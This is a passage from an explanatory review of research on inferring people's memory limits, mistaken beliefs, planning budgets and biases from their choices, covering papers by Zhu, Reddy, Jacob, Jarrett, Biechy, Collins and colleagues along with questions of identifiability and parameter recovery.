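- The true value was always one of its candidates. A real person might have a $\theta$ of 0.43. If true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assistant that always settled on the nearest candidate would be wrong by 0.025 on average, nearly three times the reported error. This is the least worrying item on the list, since an error of 0.025 would seldom change what help to give.
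- It knew how noisy the person's choices were, as the algorithm doesn't estimate $\tau$. With the invented numbers, someone with $\theta = 0.1$ would go back on 19% of trips. A person who never forgets but carelessly goes back equally often would look the same. After ten trips on which they went back twice, an assistant that expected a careless return only 2% of the time would favour $\theta = 0.1$ over the true value of 0 by about 20 to 1.

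The last of these mistakes can also happen in reverse, when a model without forgetting treats the effects of forgetting as noise. *Uncertainty of treatment efficacy moderates placebo effects on reinforcement learning* compared two models of the same people's choices, one with forgetting and one without. People's forgetting rates and choice randomness in the first model together explained 71% of the variation in their noise in the second. Forgetting and randomness can sometimes be told apart, however. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* assumes that the value people attach to an option drifts towards a default while they aren't choosing it. Under this assumption, forgetting changes how likely people are to return to that particular option, whereas randomness affects all their choices.

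Testing the method on simulated people has another problem. Zhu and colleagues appear to have used the same trained policies both to move the simulated people and to score their moves. Policies trained separately by trial and error usually pick up quirks unrelated to memory, such as a habit of pausing at a particular square, and the assistant could have recognized a simulated person by such a habit.

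The confusion between 0.4 and 0.6 gives some reason to suspect that the assistant relied on quirks of the trained policies. If behaviour changed smoothly with memory, 0.5 should have been at least as easy to confuse with 0.4 as 0.6 was, but Zhu and colleagues name only 0.4 and 0.6 as the remaining candidates. A simple check would be to train a second set of policies from a different random start, then use one set to generate the people's actions and the other to score them. If the error rose sharply, the assistant had been relying on quirks.

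A broader check is to generate behaviour from several models and test whether the method can identify which one produced it. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* did this for six models, some with forgetting, of how people learn the value of objects. It simulated each model with known settings, then fitted all six to the results. Zhu and colleagues fitted only the model that had generated the data, so their experiment shows that the assistant can find $\theta$ when the model is right, but not that it would detect a wrong model.

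### Memory limits estimated from real choices

Zhu and colleagues used no human participants, and no later test of their method on people has been found. However, psychologists do estimate rates of forgetting from people's choices in other tasks. In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, 36 younger and 42 older adults learned which action went with each picture. The fitted model combined a fast memory that fades with slower learning from reward. The fast memory lost an average of 17.4% of its strength per trial in the younger group and 32.4% in the older group. At those rates, 47% of its strength would remain after four trials in the younger group and 21% in the older group. According to the paper, this kind of forgetting can look like a difficulty in learning, so researchers using a model without it could misinterpret the older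 group's mistakes.

Those estimates are encouraging for the general idea, but they come from an easier problem. The researchers chose the task, knew which answers earned rewards and fitted the model after the experiment, while the assistant must make its estimate as it watches. Forgetting also works differently in these models, where a weakened memory still makes the right answer more likely, whereas a memory of something seen in the maze is either intact or gone.

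Fitting a model to real choices still requires assumptions about noise. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* estimates a similar decay rate for adolescents, but fixes the rationality parameter at 50. This setting assumes that people almost always choose the option they have learned to value most, so other parts of the model, including forgetting, have to account for most of their inconsistent choices.

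With real people, there is also no true $\theta$ to compare an estimate with. One solution is to measure memory separately. *Working memory and attention in choice* estimates from people's choices that memory leaks at a rate of about 7.4%. Its model predicts that people who rely more on recent information when choosing will also do worse on a separate test of working memory. A version of the maze for human participants could also stop them now and then to ask which object they had seen. Their answers would show whether the assistant was right about what they remembered, which the simulations did not report.

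*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, studies a different limit: the effort a user needs to check a suggestion. An assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, and the user accepts or rejects them. A rejection may mean that the user dislikes the change or that checking it takes too much effort. From these answers, the assistant infers what the user wants, how much effort checking takes them and how consistently they respond, so it no longer has to know the goal or the level of noise in advance. It updates an exact probability for every combination of candidate values instead of using a particle filter. But the users are again simulated with the same model that the assistant uses to interpret them, and the experiments measure how well the assistant helps, not how accurately it estimates each quantity.

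## Other mental limits that have been inferred from behaviour

Other researchers had inferred mental limits from behaviour before Zhu and colleagues did. Papers published between 2018 and 2023 do this for mistaken ideas about how the world works, limits on planning, and biases in weighing evidence. As with forgetting, the true value is unknown for a real person, so showing that an estimated limit is real requires evidence beyond a good fit to the actions used to estimate it.

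### Getting the rules of the world wrong

Someone who remembers everything can still act badly if they misunderstand how things work. *Inverse Rational Control* presents a method for inferring such misunderstandings and tests it on a simulated animal that gets its food from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal gains 1 point of reward for food, loses 0.3 for opening a box, and loses 0.2 for each step of travel. It acts almost as well as it can given its beliefs, but it is wrong about how often food comes and goes.

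| Chance per step | True value | What the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The mistake affects how soon the animal tries a box again. Just after opening one, it knows the box is empty. If food appears with probability $g$ per step and disappears with probability $e$, then, ignoring the colours, the chance of finding some $k$ steps later is

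$$p_k = \frac{g}{g+e}\,\big[\,1-(1-g-e)^k\,\big]$$

For box 1, the animal puts this chance at 0.34 after two steps, so opening the box seems worth the penalty of 0.3. The true chance is 0.27, so the animal loses 0.03 on average.

An observer could explain the early return in another way. An animal that knew the true rates but felt a cost of only 0.25 would also find the box worth opening after two steps and not after one. The two animals differ mainly after longer waits, when the first thinks there is at most a 67% chance of food in box 1 and the second thinks the chance can reach 75%.

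The method therefore has to estimate the rates and costs together. It uses the animal's actions and everything the animal saw, but not its beliefs. It starts with a guess at both and works out what an animal with those values would probably have believed at each moment. It then adjusts the values to make the observed actions more probable, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Statisticians call this expectation-maximization.

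After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the simulated animal's real values, but the remaining errors offset each other. The estimates had food appearing more often and disappearing less often than the animal assumed, which would make it more willing to open boxes, but they also overstated the penalty for opening one, which would make it less willing. When the researchers simulated a second animal with the estimated values, it chose each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between openings. The estimates were therefore useful for predicting behaviour, but the researchers could detect the errors only because they knew the true values, not by comparing how the two animals behaved.

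Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, made the observer's task harder by hiding what the animal perceives. Their simulated animal has to catch a firefly by steering to where it flashed briefly on the ground and stopping there. The animal has no landmarks and can judge its movement only from the texture of the ground sliding past, so it becomes less sure of its position as it goes. The observer knows where the animal is and how it steers, but not how fast the animal thinks it is moving. The method therefore draws 50 sequences of what the animal might have perceived and averages over them.

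Zhu and colleagues needed a separate policy for each candidate mind, but Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network that can act like any of them. The network takes the animal's belief, assumptions and costs as inputs, so the observer can adjust its estimate smoothly instead of choosing from a fixed list.

With 500 fireflies, each giving about 5 to 15 time points, the estimates closely matched the values the researchers had built in. Neuroscientists already use the firefly task in experiments, but Kwon and colleagues left tests on real animals to later work. Both papers therefore show that an observer could recover an animal's wrong model of the world if that model caused its mistakes, but neither shows that real animals' mistakes have this cause.

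### What people believe about the controls of a game

Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to people. Their method starts from the value of an action as the person sees it:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s,a,s')\,\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $\hat T$ is the person's belief about what each action does, which may differ from the true transition function $T$. The method assumes that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula using these values. Given the rewards, it searches for the $\hat T$ that makes the person's actions most probable.

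Reddy and colleagues infer a person's beliefs about the controls by watching them pursue several known goals, because one set of beliefs then has to explain all the actions. If the person had only one goal, an observer could explain any action by supposing they thought it led straight there. The researchers can also require the person's expectations to be physically possible, so that a player may confuse left with right but can't expect to jump across the screen.

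In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, the method recovered the beliefs of a user who thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed and that the object would stop when they let go. The keys actually accelerated the object, so the user kept overshooting the target. The user's belief is plausible, since people underestimated or ignored inertia in a classic experiment that Reddy and colleagues cite.

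They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The nine goals were the nine places where the flags could be. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game.

Reddy and colleagues used this result to build an assistant. When the player presses a key, the assistant calculates where the player expects the spacecraft to go under the slower physics, then fires whichever thruster comes closest to producing that movement in the real game. This doesn't require information about where the player wants to land. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, in varying order. They landed significantly more often with help and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their average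 agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without it.

This is better evidence than a good fit, because a wrong account of the players' beliefs could easily have produced useless help. But the experiment compared the help only with no help. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. A third condition, in which the assistant slowed the spacecraft by the same amount without using the inferred beliefs, would have shown how much using those beliefs helped.

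The results also provide little evidence about how people differ. Reddy and colleagues based each player's help on earlier players' games, then checked that the player's own games led to the same model. So they found an error that the players shared, whereas an assistant that adjusts its reminders to one person's memory needs information about how that person differs from others.

Slow reactions are another possible explanation. Unassisted players managed 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 when they had help. Someone who understands the physics but reacts late could look much like someone who expects the game to run more slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The players' limit would then be in their planning rather than their beliefs.

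### Planning only so far ahead

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much planning someone does before acting. They point out that the Boltzmann formula accounts for how good an action is but not for how hard it is to work out that the action is good. In their example, a person in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though the walk is not longer, the person settles for the blue one.

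Suppose this person goes to the orange star 90% of the time in the easy maze and 20% of the time in the hard one. The stars are worth the same in both mazes and the walks are equally long, so for any positive $\beta$ the Boltzmann formula would favour the orange star in both. Jacob and colleagues add a search budget $m$, the number of steps of planning that the person does before choosing:

$$P(a) = \sum_{m} p(m)\,P(a \mid m)$$

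Here $p(m)$ is how often the person plans for $m$ steps. If finding the orange star takes 4 steps of planning in the easy maze and 12 in the hard one, then someone who plans for at least 4 steps 90% of the time and at least 12 steps 20% of the time would produce both percentages without any change in their preference for orange.

Computing the sum would take a long time if the observer had to solve the planning problem again for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. A search that looks 20 moves ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 moves ahead, so one long run gives the predictions for all the shorter ones.

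Jacob and colleagues first tested the budget model on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The model estimated these planning budgets almost perfectly, while a Boltzmann model fitted to the same data found no significant differences between the agents. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves, against 20% for the Boltzmann model. Picking one of the four directions at random should be right 25% of the time, so the Boltzmann model was either badly wrong or scored on something stricter than single moves, which makes the comparison less impressive. They attribute the budget model's own errors to wrong estimates of what each exit was worth. If so, the planning limit was easier to recover than the preferences.

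#### Describing colours

The other two tests used records of human behaviour. In the first, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. If most people would call that colour purple but one of the other two is also purplish, a speaker who thinks about how the listener will understand the word might say "blue" instead. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning about the other player. The data came from 948 games with nearly 47,000 rounds.

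According to the fitted model, speakers reasoned about the listener only when the three colours were hardest to tell apart. The least successful players never did so, while the more successful ones did so some of the time. These patterns are plausible, but the model's predictions provide little support for them. A model in which nobody reasons about the other player identified the intended colour from the speaker's words 83.3% of the time. The budget model was right 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by success and 82.7% when they grouped rounds by difficulty. Success is also a weak independent check on the model, because it comes from the same games and depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

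#### Choosing chess moves

The chess test can be better checked against outside evidence. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from human games to suggest likely moves and judge positions. They then added a search that uses the network to look ahead, and estimated how many positions players examine before moving. This estimate used about 75,000 moves, each recorded with the player's rating and the time allowed. The rival model keeps the amount of search fixed and varies how far players trust the search over their first instinct.

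| How the researchers grouped the moves | Moves predicted by the budget model | Moves predicted by the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| By the player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| By the opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| By the time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The network without any search predicted 42.06%, so looking ahead improves predictions by about two percentage points. Varying the budget adds about half a point or less over the rival. The stronger evidence is that the estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

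Time is the most convincing of the three because the rules of the game fix it in advance. If the budget measures thinking, it should be larger in slow games than in very fast ones, and it was. Some of the difference could still arise because different people choose slow games. Memory could be tested in a similar way. If some people in a maze were allowed to write down what they saw, their estimated rate of forgetting should fall.

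The link with players' ratings is harder to interpret. The model uses the same network to judge positions for every player, so a strong player who sees a good move at a glance will look like an average player who searches further. An assistant that mistook one for the other might offer a strong player more time than they could use. Jacob and colleagues also estimated budgets for groups of players, so they don't show that a budget estimated from one person's games would be accurate.

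### Several limits in one model

A person may have more than one limit, and different limits can lead to the same action. Jarrett and colleagues built a model with three adjustable settings. Flexibility is how readily someone departs from their usual actions when others are more valuable. Optimism is how far they lean towards convenient ideas about how the world works. Adaptivity is how well they tolerate surprising changes in what they believe. The researchers specify what the person ought to want, then use the method to infer the three settings.

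The formula for optimism resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it applies to beliefs instead of actions:

$$p(w) \;\propto\; p_0(w)\, e^{\omega K(w)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible account of how the world works, $p_0(w)$ is the probability an unbiased person would give it, and $K(w)$ is how well things would turn out if it were true. The person is unbiased when the optimism $\omega$ is zero, gives extra weight to accounts under which they would do well when it is positive, and is pessimistic when it is negative.

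Jarrett and colleagues tested the model on simulated doctors who can keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. Rewards shrink by 5% with each step of delay. A doctor who knows all this will be 84% sure that a patient is ill after two positive tests and 93% sure after three. After two, a diagnosis is worth 2.9 on average and testing again about 3.2. After three, a diagnosis is worth 6.6 and testing again about 5.4. An unbiased doctor therefore waits for a third positive test.

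Two of the simulated doctors stopped testing after the second test. One overestimated how accurate the tests were. Someone who thought each test was right 80% of the time would be 94% sure after two. The other judged the tests' accuracy correctly but adapted poorly to surprises, and so settled for less evidence. The method could distinguish these two kinds of doctor from 1,000 simulated case histories.

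Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treated both doctors as unbiased and attributed their haste to their preferences. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered to them about 2.7 and 2.6 times as much as a correct one, well below the true figure of 3.6. The two estimates differed by much less than their uncertainty of about 0.3, so this approach couldn't distinguish the doctors. But the new method had an important advantage, because the researchers had supplied it with the doctors' preferences. This mattered because an unbiased doctor who cared 2.7 times as much about a wrong diagnosis as a correct one would also stop after two positive tests.

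The researchers then applied the model to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, looking at when clinicians ordered a brain scan. They assumed a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. They report $1/\omega$, so a larger number means less optimism.

| Patients | Reported $1/\omega$ | Extra weight on an account that is better by 1 point |
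|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| Carriers of ApoE4, a genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians were less optimistic about carriers and women, and even less so about patients over 75. But the three groups hardly differ in the last column, which follows from the formula. The clinicians' estimated optimism is close to zero for each group, and the only sizeable difference is from the figure for all patients.

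As an outside check, the results agree with medical knowledge about who is at risk. This is weak evidence of a bias, because an unbiased clinician would also have good reason to treat higher-risk patients differently. If the model doesn't use the correct risk for each group, it may count an accurate belief about risk as a lack of optimism. The patients were also in a research study, and its schedule may have determined some of the scans. A clinician who valued certainty at more than 2.5 might also order extra scans without being biased.

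Jarrett and colleagues say only that the clinicians behave as if they had these settings, not that the settings describe what happens in a clinician's head. That may be enough for comparing how clinicians treat different groups of patients. An assistant that tried to correct a clinician's optimism would need evidence that the clinician was actually optimistic, such as a separate record of what they expected each scan to show.

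## When watching cannot tell a biased person from an unbiased one

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. When the assistant in the maze hesitated between two forgetting rates, it lacked only data, and more moves settled the matter. For the man at the drinks rooms, however, a strong liking for coffee with a low $\beta$ and a weak liking with a high $\beta$ can give the same probability to every possible sequence of doors, so watching him choose more doors would not help the assistant decide between them.

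An observer can tell two explanations apart only if they give different probabilities to something the observer might see. Biechy and colleagues apply this test to whether a person is biased. They call the answer identifiable from actions only if no biased person, in any environment, produces the same probabilities of actions as any unbiased person in any environment. This standard is demanding because a single match is enough to fail it.

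### Misjudging results at a fixed rate

Suppose a man gets frequent headaches and keeps four remedies in a drawer. Each time he takes one, it either works or fails, but he sometimes misjudges the result because headaches also come and go by themselves. When a remedy works, he notices with probability $u = 0.75$. When it fails, he still believes it worked with probability $v = 0.15$. An assistant that reorders his supplies sees only which remedy he takes each time.

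He doesn't know that he misjudges, so he applies Bayes' rule to his judgements as if they were all correct. He chooses a remedy by Thompson sampling, which means he draws a success rate for each remedy at random from his current beliefs and takes the remedy with the highest draw. He therefore mostly takes the remedy he thinks is best, but still tries others while he is unsure.

If remedy $k$ really works with probability $\mu_k$, he will judge that it worked with probability

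$$\nu_k = u\,\mu_k + v\,(1-\mu_k)$$

Biechy and colleagues give an example with these values of $u$ and $v$ and four options:

| Remedy | Really works | Works and he notices | Fails but he thinks it worked | Seems to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.2625 | 0.0975 | 0.36 |

Now imagine another man who never misjudges a result, and whose remedies really do work at the rates in the last column. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two men start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, every sequence of choices is equally probable for both of them, however long it is. The proof goes one headache at a time:

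1. Before the first headache, the men have the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to take any given remedy.
2. Whichever remedy $k$ they take, each man records a success with probability $\nu_k$. For the biased man, this combines the successes he notices with the failures he misjudges. For the unbiased man, it is simply how often the remedy works.
3. Every possible record of remedies and results is therefore equally probable for both men. Men with the same record have the same beliefs, so they are again equally likely to take any given remedy next, and the argument repeats.

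A rule that guesses from a man's choices whether he is biased must therefore call both men biased equally often. If it correctly calls the biased man biased 80% of the time, it will also call the unbiased man biased 80% of the time. An observer that starts with even odds on which man it is watching will still have even odds after seeing his choices during a thousand headaches.

In simulations, Biechy and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on 10,000 sequences of choices from each kind of person and also estimated the best possible decision rule. Given up to 800 choices, all three were right about half the time (0.500, give or take 0.003). A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better. The theorem already guaranteed this result, so it mainly confirms that the simulation matched the mathematics. More informatively, an observer that also saw the real payoffs grew increasingly sure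 which kind of person it was watching.

### When the hidden bias does little harm

The assistant can't detect the man's bias, but it can still learn which remedy is best for him. As long as $u$ is greater than $v$, a remedy that works more often also seems to work more often, so remedy C ranks first in both columns. Misjudging shrinks the differences between remedies, here to 60% of their true size. The gap between C and B falls from 0.10 to 0.06, so he needs nearly three times as many tries to tell them apart.

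The order reverses if $v$ is greater than $u$. Biechy and colleagues include a case with $u = 0.30$ and $v = 0.80$, in which failures are mistaken for successes more often than real successes are recognized. At those rates, remedy A would seem to work 70% of the time and remedy C only 50%. The man would settle on the worst remedy in the drawer, and the assistant would keep ordering more of it. However, few people can be so consistently wrong about results they experience themselves.

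The theorem also applies only if each outcome has a real payoff that is separate from how the outcome seems to the person. Whether a tablet relieves the man's headache is partly separate from how it seems to him, but whether he enjoys a song is much less so. If his enjoyment is all that matters, the payoff he perceives is the real one, and there is no bias to find.

### Misjudging that depends on what the person expects

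Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. In their model, a person always recognizes a success, but may take a failure for a success, and does so more often the better they think the option is. In one of their simulations, a person who expects an option to succeed with probability $m$ takes a failure for a success with probability

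$$1-(1-m)^2$$

This is 44% when the person expects a success rate of 0.25, 75% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.9.

A bias like this can keep someone from trying alternatives. Suppose the man starts out expecting one remedy to work two times in three and each of the others one time in four. He will probably take the favourite first. Every success he records, real or imagined, raises his opinion of it. He then becomes less likely to notice its next failure and less likely to try anything else. Biechy and colleagues prove that both probabilities can shrink fast enough to leave a positive chance that he never tries another remedy. The proof assumes that he initially gives little weight to the possibility that one of the others is almost perfect.

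The trap is surprisingly strong in their simulation. The favourite actually works half the time, yet if the man took nothing else, the formula gives an 82% chance that he would never notice a failure, even over an unlimited number of headaches.

Biechy and colleagues measure the harm from the bias by regret, the reward a person loses by not always choosing the best option. After 1,000 rounds, the biased people had 17 times the regret of unbiased people with the same starting beliefs. They lost about 0.3 of a success per round, or roughly 300 in total, compared with about 18 for the unbiased people. This ratio depends on the length of the simulation, because unbiased people make fewer and fewer mistakes while trapped people keep losing at the same rate. It also depends on the starting beliefs, which favoured a mediocre option and were equally pessimistic about the best one, which actually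 succeeded 80% of the time.

Whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone is an open question. The proof for fixed misjudgement doesn't apply here, because its second step requires each remedy to seem to work at a constant rate. To a trapped man, his favourite remedy seems to work more and more often, and no remedy with a fixed success rate would look like that to an unbiased man. But this difference helps the assistant only if it can assume that success rates are fixed. If a remedy really became more effective with use, an unbiased man could give it exactly the same probability of success as the trapped man does after every possible record, and the step-by-step proof would apply again. Headache tablets seldom improve with use, but people do get more out of an instrument or a language with practice. An assistant that sees someone stick with the violin could not tell from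 this alone whether they are ignoring their failures or getting better.

### Making an option fail on purpose

An observer that can intervene may be able to detect confirmation bias by making the person's favourite option fail. In the headache example, the assistant could secretly replace the man's favourite tablets with dummies. Suppose he starts out as if he had seen the tablets work five times and fail once, so he expects them to work 83% of the time. He expects two alternatives to work 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 dummies, an unbiased man expects $5/22$, or 23%, and has probably switched to an alternative, while a man who took every failure for a success expects $21/22$, or 95%, and keeps taking the tablets.

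Biechy and colleagues simulated two versions of this test with these starting beliefs. In one, the observer makes the person choose the failing option every round. In the other, the person chooses freely, and the observer makes the option fail whenever the person picks it.

| Correct verdicts | Rounds needed, forced choices | Rounds needed, free choices | Failures an unbiased person suffers, free choices | Guaranteed limit, forced choices |
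|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 6 | 5 | 105 |
| 90% | 11 | 17 | 8 | 180 |
| 95% | 16 | 27 | 10 | 260 |

The guaranteed limit is a number of rounds proven to always be enough, and the simulated tests needed far fewer. Letting people choose freely lengthens the test but causes about 40% fewer failures for unbiased people at the strictest level, because they soon stop choosing the failing option.

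These results assume a very strong bias: at the settings used, a person with those starting beliefs would notice only about one failure in 3,600. Biechy and colleagues also tried weaker biases, with the other settings unchanged. The test with free choices still worked when people initially noticed one failure in 12, but when they initially noticed one in nine, it had not reached 95% accuracy after 600 rounds. Forced choices still worked at one in nine, in about 24 rounds. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how strong the bias is in humans. When Qwen3-4B played the user, it reported at most 35% of failures as successes.

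The test also requires the observer to know how confident the person was at the start. Someone who had really seen a remedy work 50 times and fail once would need more than 80 failures in a row before expecting less from it than from the better alternative. If an assistant believed he had seen only a handful of successes and gave him 16 dummies, it would call him biased for drawing a sensible conclusion from his experience.

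Forced failures may reveal nothing about someone who misjudges at a fixed rate. Suppose the man sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for a success, so $v = 0$. He then records every dummy as a failure, just as an unbiased man would, and the assistant cannot tell the two apart however it times the dummies. If $v$ is above zero, he will occasionally think a dummy worked, which an unbiased man never would. An observer could then distinguish them, but Biechy and colleagues do not prove how long this would take. They analyse only forced failures. Forced successes would be a natural alternative when $v = 0$, because a man who notices 75% of successes would record fewer of them than an unbiased man.

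Biechy and colleagues do not propose using their test on people as it stands. They expect that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and make them lose trust in the system, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Letting people choose freely does not solve the problem of consent. The researchers want evaluations to take place in low-stakes settings, with people who have agreed to take part and can verify the evidence against their beliefs. The evaluations should also allow for the possibility that the person is right, and stop once further information isn't worth the burden. The man could agree to take unlabelled tablets for a month, some of them dummies, and see the results afterwards. But he would then be watching for dummies, and the theorem does not cover someone who knows that some failures are deliberate. Even if the test found a bias, it would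 not show how to correct it.

### Why the memory limit could be found

The success of Zhu and colleagues in recovering memory limits by watching does not contradict this theorem, because their observer knew much more.

| What the observer knows | Zhu and colleagues | Biechy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Yes | Yes |
| What the person sees or experiences | Yes | No |
| How the environment works | Yes | No |
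| What the person is trying to achieve | Yes | Yes, but not which option achieves it |

Zhu and colleagues chose this setting to make the inference tractable. Unlike their observer, the one in the headache example cannot work out what an unbiased person would believe. It can explain the choices by a bias or by different remedies, because it knows nothing about either.

Knowing how well the remedies work would already help. Suppose the assistant learns from clinical trials that remedy A works 20% of the time and remedy B 50%, and estimates from the man's choices that he sees them as working 27% and 45% of the time. The slope between these two points gives $u - v$:

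$$u - v = \frac{0.45-0.27}{0.50-0.20} = 0.6$$

So $v = 0.27 - 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.15$ and $u = 0.75$. In practice the estimates would be rough because he rarely takes remedies he thinks are poor, but the assistant's problem would now be a lack of data.

Biechy and colleagues suggest that an observer might also learn how good the options are from the combined behaviour of many users who face them, leaving only a few users whose behaviour is still ambiguous and who would need an intervention. This can fail if most users share a bias, or if the observer is willing to believe anything about the options, because a biased population can then look like an unbiased one with different options.

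The recovery of $\theta$ also doesn't prove that memory limits are identifiable in general, because the simulations only show that 11 values led to different behaviour in one maze. If the time limit were so short that visiting the room wasn't worthwhile for anyone with $\theta$ of 0.8 or higher, they would all head straight for one of the ends and guess. Apart from random errors, they would behave identically, and even an observer with all the knowledge in the table could not tell 0.8 from 1. Identifiability depends on the situation as well as the bias, so an assistant may have to wait until the person faces a choice in which a better memory would lead them to act differently.

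### When memory passes for fast learning

Psychologists have met the same difficulty with real people. In a typical experiment, a person sees a picture, presses one of three buttons and finds out whether it was the right one for that picture. A common model assumes that the person keeps an estimate $Q$ of how good each button is for each picture and updates it after every result $r$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

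$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a single success raises it from 0 to 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate rises to 1, and the person will probably press the same button next time. Someone who remembers the last answer would probably press it too. A researcher whose model leaves out memory will conclude that this second person learns very fast.

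Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, separated working memory from slow learning by varying how many pictures people had to learn at once and how long each picture took to reappear. Working memory holds only a few things for a short time, so more pictures and longer delays should impair it much more than they impair slow learning. A model with both processes explained behaviour that a learning-only model could not, even when they implausibly gave the learning-only model a separate learning system for each number of pictures. The combined model also gave a more reasonable estimate of the learning rate.

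Misattributions like this matter most when researchers compare groups of people. The earlier finding that older adults' memories fade faster came from a version of this task with three or six pictures. In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, nearly everyone relied mainly on memory with three pictures, while most people relied mainly on slow learning with six. With only one set of three pictures, the researchers would have had much less evidence to distinguish memory from slow learning. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* warns that leaving memory out of the model could also mislead researchers about why anxiety impairs learning.

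Even when a task separates two processes, researchers may misidentify one of them. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants and examined repeated mistakes. Each picture had two wrong buttons, and someone who learns from results should avoid the one that has failed them more often. Participants did this when there were few pictures, but no longer did so with six pictures in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two of the data sets, they tended late in learning to repeat the mistake they had already made more often.

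The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit that makes the person more likely to repeat any button press, right or wrong. On its own, the habit would do no better than chance. But memory helps the person press the right buttons early on, and the habit then repeats them, so the combination looks like learning from reward. If Collins is right, the slow process that Collins and Frank separated from memory was probably not learning from reward.

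This problem also affects the evidence for confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues cite experiments in which people update their estimates more after good results than after bad ones, but Collins notes that a tendency to repeat earlier choices can produce the same pattern. Someone who keeps taking the same tablet after it fails may have misjudged the failure, or may have noticed it and taken the tablet again out of habit. A reminder of past failures might help someone who misjudged them, but it would tell someone acting out of habit nothing new.

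Even careful modelling does not always resolve these confounds. In *Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning*, people learned more slowly when the pictures looked alike. The researchers could not tell whether similar pictures lowered the learning rate or confused people at the moment of choice, and they suspected that their experiment was too simple to separate the two explanations.

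### Testing whether a method can recover what it estimates

Researchers can look for such problems before they study anyone. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend parameter-recovery tests, in which the researcher simulates people with known parameter values and checks whether the fitting method recovers those values. Zhu and colleagues did this with $\theta$.

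Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a person choosing between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. After 1,000 choices, the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were mostly good when $\beta$ was between 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. Large values of $\beta$ are hard to tell apart because people who have learned the payout rates rarely pick the worse machine. They pick it about once in 400 choices if their $\beta$ is 10, and about once in 160,000 if it is 20. More choices would help distinguish these people. But when $\beta$ is zero, the person ignores what they have learned and chooses at random, so no number of choices would reveal their learning rate.

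Repeating the test with longer simulations can distinguish the two problems. If the errors keep shrinking, the researcher needs more data. If they level off well above zero, the parameters are probably not identifiable from that kind of data, though a faulty fitting method could have the same effect. Wilson and Collins suggest another check: whether the estimates of two parameters rise and fall together even though their true values were unrelated. If so, a change in one parameter can make up for a change in the other in the model, as with $\beta$ and the man's supposed liking for coffee.

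Wilson and Collins emphasize that even a successful test describes only the best case, because real minds are more complicated than the model that generated the data. The result also depends on what information the researcher gives the fitting method. If the method received the true success rates of the four remedies, a long enough test could recover $u$ and $v$, and the method would seem sound. But an assistant that saw only the man's choices would fail with the same method, because it wouldn't have those rates. A fair test must therefore withhold from the method any information the assistant won't have.

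## Why a person's limits and wishes are hard to separate

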